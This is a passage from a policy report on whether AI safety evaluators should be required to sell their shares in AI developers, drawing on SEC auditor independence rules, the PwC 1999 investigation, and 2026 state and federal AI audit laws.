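An auditor at a firm with hundreds of clients can break the rule by accident, for example when the firm wins a client whose shares she already owns. Under SEC rules, the firm keeps its independence if the auditor didn't know about the problem and corrected it promptly, and the firm had an adequate system of controls. Otherwise the client may need a new audit by another firm, which gives firms a strong reason to maintain such a system.

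The SEC requires firms that audit more than 500 SEC-registered companies to tell their professionals which companies they must stay independent of, usually through a restricted list that they check before investing. The firm must also record partners' and managers' investments in an automated system, so it can find which of them own shares in a new client. Every year it must train its staff and test whether they are following the rules, and it must be able to discipline those who aren't. Firms commonly ask staff to confirm their compliance in writing each year and check some of the answers against brokerage statements.

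These firms must also require partners and covered persons to promptly report any job negotiations with a client. The firm must then take the person off the audit immediately and review the work they have already done. Under that procedure, the METR evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic in November 2026 would have had to leave the assessment, and a colleague would have checked their part of it.

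The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), an outside body that Congress created in 2002, inspects accounting firms. It can fine firms and ban individuals from working for them.

### The PricewaterhouseCoopers review

In January 1999 the SEC (1999) censured PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), one of the world's largest accounting firms. In more than 70 instances, some of its partners and managers, and its pension fund, had bought securities of companies the firm audited. PwC agreed to set up a $2.5 million fund to educate auditors about independence.

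The case had started in the Tampa office of Coopers & Lybrand, where three people had owned securities of clients they worked for. Coopers & Lybrand merged with Price Waterhouse in July 1998 to form PwC. PwC officials wrote to the firm's partners that the Tampa violations were "aberrant", but the settlement also required PwC to investigate the rest of the firm under an outsider's supervision. The SEC chose Jess Fardella, a New York lawyer, to supervise the investigation.

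*Report of the Internal Investigation of Independence Issues at PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (Fardella, Hollander-Blumoff and colleagues, 2000) describes the review, in which PwC emailed about 39,400 people in March 1999 and asked them to report every violation since the firm's last general check, in fiscal year 1997. The email warned in bold capitals that a false answer could lead to criminal charges and that staff might have to hand over brokerage statements. About half the answers came in after the two-week deadline, and PwC had to threaten the last few people with disciplinary action.

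After removing people who had left or weren't subject to the rules, PwC had answers from 36,170 professionals, who reported 8,064 violations. Partners made up 7% of the respondents but reported 6,558 of the violations, or 81%. One reason is that the rules at the time required every partner to be independent of every client, while most other staff had to be independent only of clients they or their office worked for.

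PwC then checked a random sample of staff against their financial records, and Fardella's law firm reviewed some of this work. The SEC announced that 77.5% of the partners in the sample had failed to report at least one violation, even though they knew their answers might be checked.

Fardella and colleagues attributed most of the violations and omissions to mistakes, laxity and insensitivity to the rules, though at least one person admitted breaking the rules on purpose. Some interviewees had forgotten what they owned, and others hadn't checked the restricted list or had found it hard to search.

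The total of 8,064 makes the violations look more serious than they were. Someone with money in five funds from the same prohibited fund family was counted as having five violations, and a husband and wife who both held the same prohibited stock were counted as having two. The database didn't record dollar values, so a small holding counted as much as a large one. The magazine CFO reported that about half of the violations were related to the merger of Price Waterhouse and Coopers & Lybrand, which suddenly required each firm's partners to be independent of the other's clients. A letter in the Journal of Accountancy's *Critical of Special Report* (2000) cited the SEC chairman's description of the vast majority of the violations as "minor and inadvertent", and argued that they wouldn't be violations under the rules he was proposing.

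Fardella and colleagues didn't investigate whether any of these holdings affected an audit, but they came across no sign of it. PwC's leaders told partners that the findings were embarrassing but had not "in any way" impaired the firm's objectivity, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe of Leading Accounting Firm Finds Ethical Lapses*. The leaders couldn't have known that, since nobody had compared the audits of partners who owned shares with those of partners who didn't. Auditors in experiments have also shown bias with much less at stake.

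The SEC also asked the other large firms to examine themselves through a voluntary "look-back" program. Each firm would hire independent counsel to oversee a review of prohibited holdings over at least nine months. In return, the SEC would not take enforcement action against the firms or their staff for any but the most serious violations, according to *Closed Independence Matters*. The accountants' professional association separately investigated some PwC professionals. Late in 2000, the SEC adopted the present system of covered persons, so most partners no longer had to avoid every client's shares.

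The random sample is the most useful part of this case for AI evaluators. METR relies on employees to report their own shares, and at PwC self-reporting missed violations by most of the partners tested. A small evaluator could ask a few randomly chosen employees for their account statements each year, which would take an afternoon.

### More recent penalties

Regulators still penalize accounting firms for failures in these systems. On 28 March 2024 the PCAOB fined PwC $2.75 million for quality control violations relating to independence, according to its *All Enforcement Updates*.

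Staff who check employees' financial disclosures may need oversight themselves. Accounting Today's *PCAOB sanctions former BF Borgers partner* reports that for nearly two years, staff in PwC Singapore's independence office understated how often employees failed to report their financial interests properly or on time, partly by classifying failures as self-reported when they weren't. An evaluator's operations manager might be tempted to do something similar if developers demanded a clean record.

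Enforcement has weakened recently. The PCAOB brought 37 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). However, CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reports that in November 2026 the SEC gave final clearance to a PCAOB standard on firms' quality controls, due to take effect on 15 December.

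### The rule applied to AI evaluators

The table shows who could keep a holding and still do the work if Rule 2-01 applied to AI evaluation, with the evaluator treated as the accounting firm and the developer as the client.

| Invented case | Barred? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tester with $2 million in the developer's vested shares | Yes | She is on the engagement team |
| Tester with one $200 share in the developer | Yes | Direct investments have no minimum |
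| Chief executive with the developer's shares who runs no tests | Yes | The chain of command includes the chief executive |
| Tester whose husband works for the developer and owns its shares | Yes | He is immediate family |
| Tester whose husband works there but has no equity | Depends on his job | Only certain jobs count |
| Tester of Google's models with a diversified index fund that holds Google | No | She owns far less than 5% of the fund |
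| Tester of Google's models with shares in Google's parent, Alphabet | Yes | A direct investment in the client |
| Tester of Anthropic's models with OpenAI shares | No | OpenAI isn't the client |
| Researcher with the developer's shares who has no role in the test | Usually no | She isn't a covered person |

Ruth, the hypothetical evaluator with $2 million in shares, could join the team if she sold everything before her organization signed a contract or began work. If no tender offer came in time, she would have to work on something else. Selling might not be enough for every model, though. Former employees of an audit client can't take part in an audit of any period in which they worked there. The closest equivalent would be to bar Ruth from testing any model that the developer was already training before she left, even if she no longer held shares.

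A chief executive would have fewer options. The invented evaluator described earlier dealt with its chief executive's shares by having a deputy run the test and report to the board. That probably wouldn't satisfy Rule 2-01, which expressly includes the chief executive in the chain of command. She would have to sell her shares, or the evaluator would have to turn down the work. A pledge to donate them, like Barnes's, wouldn't be enough.

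The SEC makes an exception for some spouses who receive shares in an audit client as part of their pay. If an auditor is covered by the ban only because she is a partner in the same office, or because she did other work for the client, her husband can keep the shares until 30 days after he becomes free to sell them. The exception doesn't extend to the families of people who carry out the audit or supervise it.

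If an auditor's husband owns no shares in a client, whether the auditor can work on its audit depends on his job there. He can work in the client's canteen but can't be its finance director. In AI evaluation, the equivalent of the finance director's job would be any that shapes what the evaluator examines, such as writing the developer's safety case or running its internal tests. An evaluator's husband could work in sales at the developer unless he had shares in it.

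The treatment of index funds depends on how concentrated they are. An undiversified technology fund with 25% of its money in Alphabet would count as a direct investment in Google, so a tester of Google's models couldn't own any of it. If the fund had 15% in Alphabet, the investment would normally be indirect, and the question would be whether it was material. Fardella and colleagues explain that the rules PwC followed in 1999 usually set the threshold at 5% of the owner's net worth. A tester with $100,000 of a $400,000 net worth in the fund would have an indirect interest in Alphabet of $15,000, or just under 4% of net worth.

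Alphabet owns part of Anthropic. A tester of Anthropic's models who owned Alphabet shares would break the auditors' rule only if Alphabet's stake in Anthropic was material to Alphabet and gave it significant influence over Anthropic. She would struggle to work that out herself, so the evaluation organization would have to decide whether to put Alphabet on its restricted list.

The rule is weakest on shares in competitors. Like Apollo's rule and Anthropic's condition, it would let Ruth test Anthropic's models while owning OpenAI shares. This gap matters less for accountants, because an unfavorable audit of one soft drink company does little to raise another's share price. The federal conflict law that applies to CAISI handles competitors better. An auditor-style rule would at least stop the chief executive of an evaluator like METR from owning shares in any developer it was assessing, because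 she would be in the chain of command for every assessment.

### Would METR fail an auditor's standard?

Gyges claims that METR's staff would fail the standard for auditors, mostly because of their social ties to Anthropic. Rule 2-01 treats social ties very differently from financial ones.

Nobody has published evidence that a METR employee owns shares in a company METR assesses. METR employs former staff of AI developers, as Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026) notes, but accounting firms may also hire from their clients if they keep the new employees off audits of the relevant years.

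METR's free tokens are harder to reconcile with the general standard. The SEC's staff, answering a question about gifts and entertainment, said that accountants must meet that standard even when no specific prohibition applies. A large gift of computing from a client would raise obvious questions about independence, although it gives no employee a personal stake.

The specific prohibitions don't mention friends, housemates or former partners, though a live-in partner would probably count as a spousal equivalent. For other social ties, Gyges has to rely on the general standard, and there is good precedent for doing so. In 2016 Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle SEC charges over two audit partners who had become too close to their clients, and the SEC didn't need to show that either partner owned shares. One was in a romantic relationship with a client's chief accounting officer, and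 the other had a close friendship with a client's finance chief.

Gyges is right that personal relationships alone can make an auditor unfit for a job, but that doesn't mean all of METR would be disqualified. The cases against Ernst & Young concerned particular partners on particular audits, and a firm can usually assign someone else. At METR, the relationships that matter are those of the six people inside Anthropic, their supervisors and the chief executive. METR's note that "some" staff have strong social ties doesn't show whether any of these people have a disqualifying relationship. METR could disclose whether any of the six has lived with or dated an Anthropic employee.

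A reasonable investor might still object if most of the six had ordinary friends at Anthropic, and METR may not have enough staff to replace them all. Accounting firms limit such familiarity by rotating lead partners, who must leave an audit after five years and stay away for another five. METR hasn't been at Anthropic long enough for a five-year limit to matter, but it could set a shorter one for its embedded staff, who see Anthropic's staff every day.

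In an earlier post, METR wrote that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, and described that work as informal pilots or research collaborations under confidentiality agreements. Its embedded work at Anthropic is much closer to an audit, so it is reasonable to hold METR to a higher standard now.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An auditor who hides shares in a client can lose her license, and her firm can lose the right to audit public companies. An AI evaluator who hides shares in a developer might lose her job and her reputation. No regulator licenses evaluators, so an evaluation organization that adopted Rule 2-01 would have to enforce the rule itself. Developers submit to outside testing voluntarily or under new laws, and Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding are not settled, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI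 and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

Auditors are also easier to replace than AI evaluators. PwC had about 39,000 professionals in the US in 1999, so it could find another accountant when one owned shares in a client. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes METR as the only evaluator so far with Anthropic's highest level of access. thezvi reports that Apollo's team at OpenAI has six people, who will work there for four months. Losing two of them to a rule on shares could seriously weaken the assessment. This is a good reason to plan ahead and give evaluators time to sell their shares, but a weaker reason to let them keep the shares while they test.

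Most of the shares that put auditors in breach of the ownership ban are easy to sell. An audit partner who finds a client's stock in her account can sell it right away, while an evaluator with shares in a private developer may have to wait a year for a tender offer. Rule 2-01 gives extra time to people who inherit shares they can't yet sell, but it would give none to an evaluator who earned her shares in a previous job.

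Auditors also have a conflict of interest that METR has avoided. The companies they audit pay them, often for decades, and can replace them if unhappy with their work. The SEC forbids fees that depend on the audit's result but allows the client to pay. An accountant can therefore lose her independence by owning one share in a client that pays her firm millions. Faculty could copy the ban on shares in full and still have the larger conflict of interest, because Anthropic pays it.

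The SEC exempts small firms, those with fewer than five public audit clients and fewer than ten partners, from having to rotate their partners, provided the PCAOB reviews each affected audit at least once every three years. It does not exempt them from the ban on owning shares.

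## Laws and proposals that would require evaluators to divest

None of the American laws on AI audits copies the rule that bars accountants from owning shares in the companies they audit. Illinois and California passed three laws in 2026 that deal with AI auditors' financial interests, and a bill in Congress would add federal rules. All four restrict the audit organization more clearly than its staff, and none expressly orders an individual to sell anything.

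### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* on 6 July 2026. Under the Act, a developer with over $500 million in annual revenue may not hire an auditor if either of them "has a financial interest in the other party". *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to make large AI developers hire an independent third party to audit them every year. The audits start in 2028.

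That rule has no minimum, so an audit firm that owned one share in the developer would break it. But the Act doesn't define "financial interest" or settle whether an employee's shares count as the firm's. Suppose a firm owns no shares in a developer but assigns Ruth, the hypothetical evaluator with $2 million in the developer's shares, to lead the audit. Under a literal reading of the Act, the firm has no financial interest, so the developer may hire it.

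The Act also requires the auditor's report to list everyone who worked on the audit and describe any conflicts of interest, which supports the literal reading. If one employee's shares disqualified the whole firm, there would be less need for this disclosure, though it would still reveal conflicts such as job offers and friendships. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* also describes the ban as covering the developer and the auditor, and doesn't mention the auditor's staff. The Act therefore probably bans holdings by the organization and requires only disclosure of holdings by individuals.

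The disclosure reaches the public because the developer must publish the report within 30 days and can redact it only for trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security or compliance with another law. Ruth's shares don't fit easily under any of those grounds. But the Act doesn't require the report to state the size of her holding.

Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". A lawyer could argue that this imposes a stricter rule, because professional standards forbid accountants to own shares in a client. No court has had a reason to decide whether Illinois adopted that ban, since the audits haven't started.

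Only the state's Attorney General can sue under the Act, and penalties apply only to developers, so an auditor who hid her shares would face none. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion after its first day on the stock market, so the maximum first fine would be less than a millionth of its value. To protect itself, a developer can ask the auditor for a signed statement about staff holdings and check it against its own shareholder records.

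The Act also doesn't cover most of the testing discussed in this report. The annual audit checks whether the developer has met the Act's requirements, including that it follow its own published safety framework. Outside evaluators who test a new model for dangerous capabilities aren't doing that audit, so neither the ban nor the disclosure requirement applies to them. Ruth could run the biological weapons tests without disclosing anything under the Act, while an auditor with $5,000 in shares would appear in a public report.

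### California's two laws

Two California laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, took their final form on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, nobody may carry out a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law, so pure capability testing probably falls outside this law too.

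A registered auditor may not take on an audit if it has a financial or other interest that "would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence. The SEC's general standard for accountants is similar, but it is accompanied by a specific ban on shares. Without such a ban, an auditor with $20,000 in shares couldn't be sure whether it passed the test, although a $2 million stake would surely fail and a $200 stake would surely pass.

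It is again unclear whether Ruth's own shares count. The law defines an AI auditor as a person, partnership or corporation that assesses AI systems for someone else, so if Ruth works for a firm, the auditor is normally the firm. Two neighboring rules do apply to individuals. Nobody may look for or negotiate a job with the audited company while working on the audit, and a firm may not assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had a job at that company with material responsibility for the subject of the audit. The legislature wrote no similar rule about individuals' shares, which suggests that the law may not cover Ruth's.

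The employment rule would have prohibited the METR evaluator's talks with Anthropic in November 2026 if the law had been in force and the assessment had been a covered audit. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final version lets them start negotiating the day after they finish. This removes much of the rule's value, because an evaluator can favor a company they hope to work for before discussing a job with it.

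The bill's rule on shares also changed. A 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis describes a ban, with an exception, on auditing a company in which the auditor has a financial interest. Lawmakers replaced the ban with the reasonableness test, which covers more kinds of relationship but is harder to apply. In the text on LegiPlex, the ban applied if "it", the auditor, had the interest, so the ban probably wouldn't have covered employees' shares either.

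Licensed accountants are exempt from these independence standards if they comply with their own profession's code. That code would generally bar an accountant on the audit from owning even one share in the audited company, but a machine-learning researcher doing the same work at an evaluation nonprofit might be able to keep $2 million in shares.

California's Government Operations Agency enforces the law. It can investigate a complaint, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General, after giving the auditor notice and a chance to fix the problem. Complaints about licensed accountants go to the state's accountancy board instead. Removal would be a much heavier penalty for a small evaluator that sells such audits than Illinois's fine is for a developer. The agency can also adopt further standards on independence, so it would not need a new law to forbid individual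 auditors to own developers' shares. It could do so before registration becomes compulsory in 2029.

SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), is weaker. It has the same agency designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risk. By January 2028, the agency must publish criteria for choosing them. It must consider whether an applicant identifies and manages conflicts of interest and keeps financial relationships from affecting its judgment. The agency could limit staff shares on that basis, or accept a promise to recuse people. It must also set up a procedure for suspending organizations whose conflicts impair their independence. But developers don't have to hire a designated organization, so an evaluator that objected to a rule on shares could operate without the designation.

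An early version of SB 813 would have required the Attorney General to write conflict-of-interest rules for AI evaluation organizations, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, the agency instead consults working groups that must include engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers probably own a lot of shares in developers. Their employers all benefit from lenient verification, and the law doesn't require the engineers to disclose their holdings before they advise on how strict the rules should be.

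### The FRONTIER Act and the White House accord

The bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to House committees on 23 July 2026 and was still pending there in September. It expires if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it. OpenAI supports its requirement for outside audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, but hasn't endorsed the whole bill.

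The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two levels of outside review. One is a yearly audit of large developers, under almost the same terms as in Illinois: neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the report must disclose the conflicts of interest of the people who did the audit. The penalty would be up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation, so a developer that kept a disqualified auditor for 30 days could owe up to $30 million.

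The largest developers would also have to hire a verification organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to report at least every six months. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to write conflict-of-interest rules, including "self-audit requirements" for the personnel and leadership of each organization. The stated purpose is to keep them independent "from the artificial intelligence industry", not merely from the developer they are assessing. A regulator could use that wording to stop someone with OpenAI shares from assessing Anthropic. Apollo's recusal rule, Anthropic's own condition and the accountants' ban all permit such an assessment.

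A senior person at the organization would sign each report to certify that the organization is free of conflicts, as the regulations define them. Subcontractors would have to follow the same rules, so an organization couldn't avoid them by hiring someone as a consultant. An organization that broke the rules could lose its license. The bill lets the department choose whether staff must sell their holdings, recuse themselves or file a confidential form, so it might not require divestment. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about the bill, reports that it also orders GAO to check every year whether the audit industry is staying independent, which would reveal whether the department had chosen too weak a rule.

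The White House accord of 29 September 2026 adds very little because it is voluntary. It also doesn't specify how the outside reviews should work, so a company could comply by hiring an evaluator whose entire team owned shares in that company.

| Law or agreement | Rule on financial interests | Shares owned by individual staff | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Bans any interest between developer and auditor | Disclosure in the audit report | Attorney General, against the developer |
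| California AB 1405 | Bans interests likely to impair independence | Unclear, and the agency could add a rule | State agency, against the auditor |
| California SB 813 | Designation depends partly on managing conflicts | No stated limit | State agency, by suspending designation |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audits | Bans any interest between developer and auditor | Disclosure in the audit report | Federal and some state attorneys general, against the developer |
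| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifiers | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Commerce Department, through licenses |
| White House accord | None specified | None specified | None |

### Who has proposed compulsory sale

Few people have proposed requiring individual evaluators to sell their holdings. AVERI has done more than most organizations to argue that AI audits should resemble financial audits, but *Frontier AI Auditing*, the paper its staff led, calls for mandatory disclosure of financial relationships, a much weaker requirement. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of September 2026 does not require evaluators to sell either.

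Anthropic's statement that evaluators "shouldn't hold equity" in the company they evaluate comes closest to requiring divestment, if it applies to individuals. It's strange that a company that gets evaluated has published a stricter condition on shares than the evaluators' own standard contains, and evaluators could easily match it.

One reason for the shortage of proposals may be that most people writing about AI audits worry about organizations that depend on developers for money. Another may be that many of the people qualified to write the proposals have worked at developers themselves, though neither reason is a good argument against a rule on shares.

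### Ways to write the rule

The simplest rule would require evaluators to sell their equity in a developer before starting work. This is easy to check and works well if the developer is publicly listed. But a private developer decides when former employees may sell, so the rule would give it a say over who can become an evaluator. The rule would have kept Barnes out of evaluation while she waited for a chance to sell her OpenAI equity.

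A more practical version lets Ruth join immediately, keeps her off any test that could affect the value of her shares, and requires her to sell at the next tender offer. The rule has to cover partial sales, since Anthropic's 2025 buyback let people sell only up to 20% of their shares. If Ruth could sell 20% of her remaining shares once a year, she would still have about a third of her original shares after five years (0.8⁵ is 0.33). She should have to sell the maximum at each offer and stay off those tests until she has sold everything.

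Developers could shorten the wait to divest by promising to buy back the whole stake of any former employee who joins an evaluator or a government testing institute. They would have to offer this to everyone on the same terms, at a price set by a formula. If a developer could choose whom to buy out, evaluation staff waiting to be paid would have a new reason to please it.

People often suggest a blind trust, in which an independent trustee manages someone's assets without telling the owner what he buys and sells. This works for a politician with a broad portfolio, but an evaluator still has a conflict of interest while the trust holds the developer's shares, because she knows they are there. US ethics law generally requires assets to be free of restrictions on sale before they enter a qualified blind trust, which rules out most private shares unless officials approve an exception. Even with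 an exception, the trustee couldn't sell the shares until the developer allowed it.

A binding donation can work if it covers the whole stake and takes effect immediately, because a transfer to an unrelated charity leaves Ruth with no financial interest in the developer. A promise to donate later is second best, but it may be the only option if the developer forbids transfers, as OpenAI did in Barnes's case. The promise should then cover all the proceeds, not 80% as Barnes's did. The recipient should not be Ruth's own employer, which would then have the same conflict.

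| Design | If the shares can't be sold yet | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sale before hiring | She can't take the job | The developer controls who is eligible |
| Sale at the next tender offer | She starts but stays off affected tests | Partial sales can take years |
| Blind trust | The shares stay in it, or can't enter | She knows what she put in |
| Binding donation of everything | She promises all the proceeds | She may still care how much the charity gets |

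Each design must also specify which companies it covers. If the rule covers only the developer under test, Ruth can keep $2 million in one developer and judge its rivals. If it covers all developers, she has to sell before doing almost any testing, and a recruit who can't yet sell her shares would mostly build tools and train colleagues until she could. A ban on holding shares in any developer makes sense for the people who decide when to stop testing and what to conclude, and for their bosses, but it should exempt ordinary index funds. For the rest of the staff, a ban limited to the company under test would provide most of the benefit with less burden.

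### The exchange over Joe Carlsmith's equity

The fullest public argument about whether people who judge AI safety should own shares took place on a forum after the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was leaving Open Philanthropy to work for Anthropic on the character and values of its model Claude. He was joining a developer, not an evaluator, so everyone already knew which company paid him, but the commenters discussed the same question that anyone writing a divestment rule has to answer.

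A critic asked why someone hired to judge whether Claude's character is safe was comfortable taking equity. The critic argued that a person in that role should first make sure he won't lose a fortune by concluding that it isn't safe. The critic also thought that people who influence risk assessments at AI companies should ideally sell their other AI stocks, though this would be hard because AI companies make up so much of the market.

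Carlsmith agreed that the equity created a real conflict of interest. He wrote that it could bias his beliefs and, even if his beliefs were accurate, make his interests differ from the world's. He thought refusing the equity would help considerably, but he still planned to accept it because the money could pay for donations, his family's security and the freedom to do his own projects later. He said he would try to arrange his life so that he could afford to leave Anthropic or see the shares lose value, and would reconsider if his role or the situation changed.

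He was less sure what the general policy should be. Developers could pay everyone in cash, or pay only safety staff in cash and match their total pay to that of other staff. If safety staff had to give up their equity without extra cash to replace it, they would earn much less than colleagues who make models more capable, and some good researchers would choose the better-paid work.

An Anthropic employee defended his equity more firmly. He couldn't recall thinking about his shares when he argued internally for things that would cost the company money. He thought that his friends, his status and even living in the Bay Area affected his judgment far more. Someone replied that people don't notice everything that influences them, so his not thinking about the money proved little. The experiments on unconscious bias support that reply. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take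 his word for it, but remained confident that the effect was tiny.

Several of these arguments are weaker for evaluators. METR doesn't pay Ruth in Anthropic shares, so making her sell isn't a pay cut. She keeps the money from shares she has already earned and gives up only the chance of further gains. Nonprofit evaluators already normally pay safety staff in cash, which Carlsmith considered as a reform for developers. And a developer's safety researcher can do valuable work without the public's trust, but an evaluator's report is of little use to people who don't trust the evaluator.

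### Arguments for and against compulsory sale

The best argument for requiring evaluators to sell their shares is that disclosure isn't enough when a stake is very large, because readers can't tell how far to discount the evaluator's conclusions. Opponents can answer that recusal removes the conflict without making anyone sell. But recusal works badly when the shareholder runs the organization, and it failed in the hypothetical team of twelve, where every lead owned shares in some developer.

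Public trust is another reason for a ban, because an evaluator that had one could truthfully say that nobody who worked on a report owns shares in any developer. A commenter in the Carlsmith exchange objected that a warning is more credible from someone who loses money by giving it, but thought this worked mainly inside a company, where colleagues own the same shares. Outsiders often suspect that alarming statements about AI are good for business, so they can't tell which conclusion is against the speaker's interest.

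The most serious objection is that a ban on owning shares in developers would drive away experienced recruits. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, expects former engineers from the major AI companies to help set up the new verification organizations. Many of them will own shares in developers, and some will refuse to sell shares that they expect to double. But those who refuse are likely to be the ones who care most about the money, and their conflicts are the worst. Evaluators would still lose some honest experts, but they could limit the loss by giving such people work with no say over results.

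Selling would leave Ruth with a federal tax bill of about $428,000, as calculated earlier, but she would eventually owe much of that anyway. She would lose the return she could have earned on the money in the meantime. If her investments grow by 7% a year and she cashes them in after five years, she would have about $2.05 million after all federal tax if she pays the tax now, or about $2.19 million if she could defer it. Paying immediately therefore costs her roughly $131,000, less than a third of the original bill. Government employees can already avoid this cost with a certificate of divestiture, and Congress could offer the same certificates to evaluators whose work is required by law.

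A recruit forced to sell shares just before a stock-market listing might give up millions, though the listing price isn't guaranteed and the shares could also fall. Evaluators could let recruits choose between selling now and staying off affected tests until after the listing, provided they choose before seeing any confidential results.

Spouses have a stronger complaint. An engineer who earned her shares at a developer shouldn't have to sell them because her husband tests AI models, and his employer has no power to make her. The fair solution is to count her shares as his but let the couple decide whether to keep them. If they do, he stays off tests that could affect the shares' value. This will still keep some people from jobs they want, especially anyone who wants to run an evaluator while married to a developer's executive, but letting that person run it would mean ignoring a stake that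 may be worth hundreds of times their salary.

Finally, some people argue that a stake in one developer matters little compared with everything else that influences an evaluator. The Anthropic employee made an unusual version of this argument. He had pledged half his equity to charity, and his colleagues, who together own vastly more, would donate to similar causes, so he would have nearly all the same charitable reasons to want Anthropic to succeed even if he owned no shares. This is a good argument about the half he pledged, but it doesn't apply to money he might spend on himself.

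He may well be right that social pressure is a stronger influence than shares. Another participant drew the opposite conclusion from this, that people should refuse the equity and also plan for how to handle their friends' influence. Selling shares is much easier than replacing one's friends, so divesting makes sense even if it removes only the smaller bias.

The claim is most convincing for small holdings. The softer wording that was worth $10,000 to Ruth in the earlier example would be worth only $1,000 to someone with $200,000 in shares, but $250,000 to someone with $50 million. Few people would risk their reputation for $1,000. A rule could therefore exempt small stakes, as federal ethics rules do for up to $15,000 in listed shares. Private shares are harder to exempt because their value can multiply between funding rounds, so an evaluator who was under the limit when she joined might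 be far over it when she wrote her report.
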